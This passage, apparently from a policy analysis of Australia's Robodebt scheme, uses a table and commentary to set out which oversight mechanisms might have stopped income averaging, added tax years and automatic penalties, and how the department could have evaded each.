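|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping inquiries to employers | Legal advice attached to the Cabinet proposal | In force in Australia | By describing the proposal misleadingly to the lawyers |
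| Averaging whenever someone did not reply | A limit on reliance | Only an idea | By counting silence as agreement with the tax data |
| Adding tax years | An approval that expires unless new evidence supports it | Not in force for schemes like this | By offering savings forecasts as evidence |
| Adding the penalty automatically | A change log that an outsider reads | Logs proposed, Ombudsman's powers in force | By claiming that policy staff had agreed |
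| Launching the full online system | Reassessment before expansion | In force in Canada for significant changes | By treating the launch as already approved |
| Continuing after January 2017 | An independent audit of case files | Partly in force, specialist body proposed | By withholding evidence |

A limit on reliance would probably have worked earliest. The director required that averaging be a last resort but set no numerical limit. If she had allowed it in at most one case in ten, the pilots would have broken the limit in 2015, before the online launch. DHS could then have gathered further evidence from a blind sample by taking a few hundred cases at random, asking the employers for fortnightly pay as officers used to, and comparing the resulting debts with those calculated by averaging.

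Cabinet needed to see the advice that Robodebt's income averaging conflicted with the Social Security Act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia has implemented the recommendations on the budget process. A legal ban would not have been enough, because the Act already based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. A history of changes to the system's register entry would have done little, because DHS and its ministers maintained in public that the system was unchanged and would presumably have left the entry unchanged too.

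An expiry date might not have prevented the added years, since the government formally approved both extensions. In November 2015, before the online system existed, DHS was already citing "successful compliance outcomes" and stating that the first extension needed no change in law or policy. Renewal would have helped only if someone had insisted on an evaluation of the pilot, and the Royal Commission found that DHS never properly evaluated it.

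In June 2016 an investigator at the Ombudsman's office noticed on a presentation slide that DHS planned to charge the automatic penalty without first contacting the person, as it had done until then. The investigator asked for the legal advice, and within weeks a DHS lawyer advised that charging the penalty this way would not satisfy the law's exception for people with a reasonable excuse. DHS launched the system anyway. The investigator could question the plan, but nobody outside the department had to approve DHS's answer before the penalties began.
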